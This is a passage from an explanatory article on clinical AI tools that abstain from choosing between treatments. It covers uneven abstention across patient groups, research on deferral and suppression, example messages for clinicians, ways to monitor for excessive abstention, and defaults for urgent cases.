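A rule that treats everyone alike can still abstain much more often for some groups of patients. Suppose treatment A is 6 points better than B for everyone, and a trial includes 5,000 patients per arm from a majority group and 556 per arm from a minority group. The standard error of the estimated difference is about 1 point for the majority and 3 for the minority. A rule that abstains unless the whole 95% confidence interval lies above 3 points would then abstain in 15% of such trials for the majority and 83% for the minority.

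Naming a treatment for the minority anyway would hide the uncertainty. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* warns that predictions are less certain for patients with uncommon characteristics, and that showing only the estimate conceals this and may cause net harm. Designers can instead combine the minority's result with the majority's. If experience suggests that effects in two such groups typically differ by about 2 points, combining the results reduces the minority's standard error from 3 to about 1.8 and its abstention rate from 83% to about 66%. But it pulls the minority's estimate towards the majority's, which may hide a real difference between the groups. Recruiting more minority patients avoids this problem but takes longer.

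Models that learn when to defer can also do so unevenly. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays. About 3% of the training images showed a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. When the methods deferred about 10% of all images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a pneumothorax.

The researchers then tested how people perform when most of the cases deferred to them have the same answer. They had 226 members of the public sort 150 images of galaxies as "smooth" or "non-smooth". Participants classified 72% of smooth galaxies correctly when half the images were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were. After a long run of identical answers, they seem to have doubted themselves and switched to the wrong one. Clinicians might likewise doubt their judgement if nearly all the patients a tool deferred needed the same treatment.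 This is speculative, because the task was not medical and the study concerned types of image rather than groups of patients.

Withholding predictions doesn't have to make care less fair. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence collaborative performance*) used two sets of hospital records, with 58,817 and 363,145 entries, to predict outcomes such as death or transfer to intensive care. They used a second model to decide which predictions to suppress, and found that when the prediction model outperformed clinicians, clinicians using it with suppression did better than clinicians alone, and fairness was no worse.

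However, the researchers simulated how clinicians would respond to the predictions, so any tendency to undertreat after an abstention might not appear in the results. They measured fairness by comparing error rates between patient groups. These rates can look fair even if the tool abstains for most patients in one group, as long as their clinicians decide well. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* identified 63 fairness measures but found gaps in how they handle uncertainty. Designers should therefore report abstention rates by group alongside error rates.

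### What an abstaining tool should still provide

When a clinical AI declines to choose between treatments, it should first state whether the patient needs treatment, then explain that the evidence can't rank the options. This guards against the undertreatment that Jabbour and colleagues found, and it gives a firm answer on whether to treat, which often matters more than which treatment to choose.

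The tool should list only the treatments that remain acceptable, because mentioning an option can lead doctors to choose it. For one patient in Sivaraman and colleagues' study, 12 of the 19 physicians whose display mentioned diuretics considered giving them, and nine did. One of the six physicians without AI considered them. These numbers are small. Participants also complained about having to look at irrelevant options. The tool should put excluded treatments in a short note with the reason for each, so that a clinician can restore one if, for example, it was excluded because of an allergy recorded by mistake.

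Each remaining treatment needs an expected outcome, along with the interval and plain-language label described earlier for the difference between treatments. Without that label, "no significant difference" can easily be misread in the same way as in the sepsis study. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* notes that patients may ask how sure the evidence is, so clinicians should have the answer ready.

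Explaining an abstention is sensible but may not be enough. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies and found that explanations can increase trust in AI but also lead clinicians to rely too much on wrong advice. A fluent explanation of why two drugs are equal could do harm if they aren't. The explanation should therefore refer to something the clinician can check, such as the number of patients studied.

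The tool should also suggest what could settle the choice. Sivaraman and colleagues found that intensive-care doctors often give a small amount of fluid and watch the response, and one doctor said that "response to treatment is diagnostic information". This works for treatments that act quickly and are easy to stop. For slower ones, a previous response, another test or the patient's preferences may help. The PETRUSHKA trial gives some support for asking patients which side effects they want to avoid, although it tested those questions together with a ranked list.

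Including all this could make the message too long to read. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, propose showing information only when it is expected to improve the decision enough. If people make mistakes in 30% of cases without it and 25% with it, its value is 5 percentage points. Their results, from non-medical tasks, also suggest that people may follow advice more when they ask for it than when it appears automatically. An abstaining tool could therefore show the essential points first and put the details behind a button.

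### Two example messages

A message for the near-equivalent result of 0.5 (−1 to 2) might read:

> We recommend treatment with either A or B, which work about equally well. About 50 in 100 patients like this one improve on either, compared with 35 without treatment. The difference between A and B is probably no more than 2 in 100, and this patient said that a difference of less than 3 in 100 would not matter. We left out C because it helps about 10 fewer patients in 100. A causes more nausea (15 in 100, against 5 on B), and B causes more weight gain (20 in 100, against 8 on A). Which would the patient rather avoid? Another trial comparing how well A and B work is unlikely to change the choice.

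For the unresolved result of 2 (−6 to 10), the message needs to discourage the reader from assuming that the treatments are equal:

> We recommend treatment, but nobody knows whether A or B works better for patients like this one. A might help anywhere from 6 fewer to 10 more patients in 100 than B. Either would probably help at least 10 more in 100 than no treatment. We left out C because the patient's record lists an allergy to it. The uncertainty is large because trials comparing A with B included only 600 patients with similar kidney disease. Has this patient taken either drug before, and if so, what happened? Does the patient have a strong reason to avoid one of them? A trial comparing the two is open at this hospital.

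The second message gives the range but not the central estimate, which slightly favours A. A careful reader could work this out, but stating it prominently might steer the choice before anyone has asked about the patient's history. If discussing that history doesn't settle the choice, the clinician could open a further line that gives the estimate as a tie-breaker.

### Detecting too much abstention

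A high abstention rate may be appropriate, because many comparisons are close. The clinic should compare the rate with the one expected from testing. If the expected rate is 30% and the tool is used for 200 patients a month, the monthly rate will usually vary by chance between about 24% and 36%. A month at 45% needs investigating. The tool may be missing test results, for example, or the mix of patients may have changed.

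The total can hide other problems, so the clinic should also track what happens after each abstention:

| What to monitor | Warning sign | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Old cases with a clearly better treatment, run through the tool each month | More abstentions than in testing | The rule has become too cautious, or its data are incomplete |
| Reason given for abstaining | "Unresolved" is much more common in one group | Too few of these patients in the studies |
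| Patients who receive no treatment | More than among similar patients who got a recommendation | Clinicians read abstention as advice not to treat |
| Treatment chosen after abstention | Nearly everyone gets the same one | Habit, or knowledge that the tool lacks |
| Time until treatment starts | Longer after abstention | Nobody is available to make the decision |

Each warning sign needs follow-up. For example, if 95% of patients get A after an abstention, the clinic could ask a sample of clinicians why. If they all mention an interaction with another common drug, the developers should add that interaction to the tool. If they say they have always used A, the abstentions aren't prompting them to consider patients' preferences.

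Monitoring by group is difficult when groups are small. With only 20 patients in a month, an expected rate of 30% could appear as anything from about 10% to 50% by chance, so the clinic has to combine several months. It also can't rely only on sex, age and ethnicity. *Generalization* notes that the patients for whom a model is unreliable may not match these categories and are often defined by a combination of characteristics. But checking many combinations produces false alarms. With 20 independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, there is a 64% chance of at least one even if nothing is wrong. After an alarm, the clinic should therefore repeat the check on new patients before changing the rule.

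### When treatment can't wait

Leaving the choice open does little to help a clinician who has to act within minutes. One of the intensive-care doctors in Sivaraman and colleagues' study said that delaying sepsis treatment probably does much more harm than overtreating at the start. Another participant complained that a display with too little data on the treatments under consideration "never really provided an answer".

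The earlier example of a clinician who picks the better treatment 60% of the time gives a rough limit on how long to deliberate. Suppose each hour of delay worsens the patient's outcome by 1 point. If the treatments differ by 8 points, the clinician gains 0.8 points over a coin toss, and 48 minutes of delay cancels that gain. If they differ by 2 points, 12 minutes is enough to cancel it. In such cases, the tool should show a default that the clinic agreed on in advance, such as "Start A now. This is our default because treatment can't wait. We don't know that A is better."

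The clinic could choose as its default the treatment with the higher estimate or the smaller possible regret, but it should also consider which one staff can start fastest and stop most easily. The default needs exceptions for patients who can't safely take it, and a set time for review. Without a review, a treatment chosen for the first hour may continue for weeks.

The need for a default can change during an illness. Doctors in the sepsis study described starting antibiotics, fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure largely by protocol, as soon as they suspected sepsis. Later decisions, such as how much more fluid to give or which support to withdraw first, varied much more from doctor to doctor. A tool could therefore give a default in the first hour and decline to choose later when the evidence can't rank the options.
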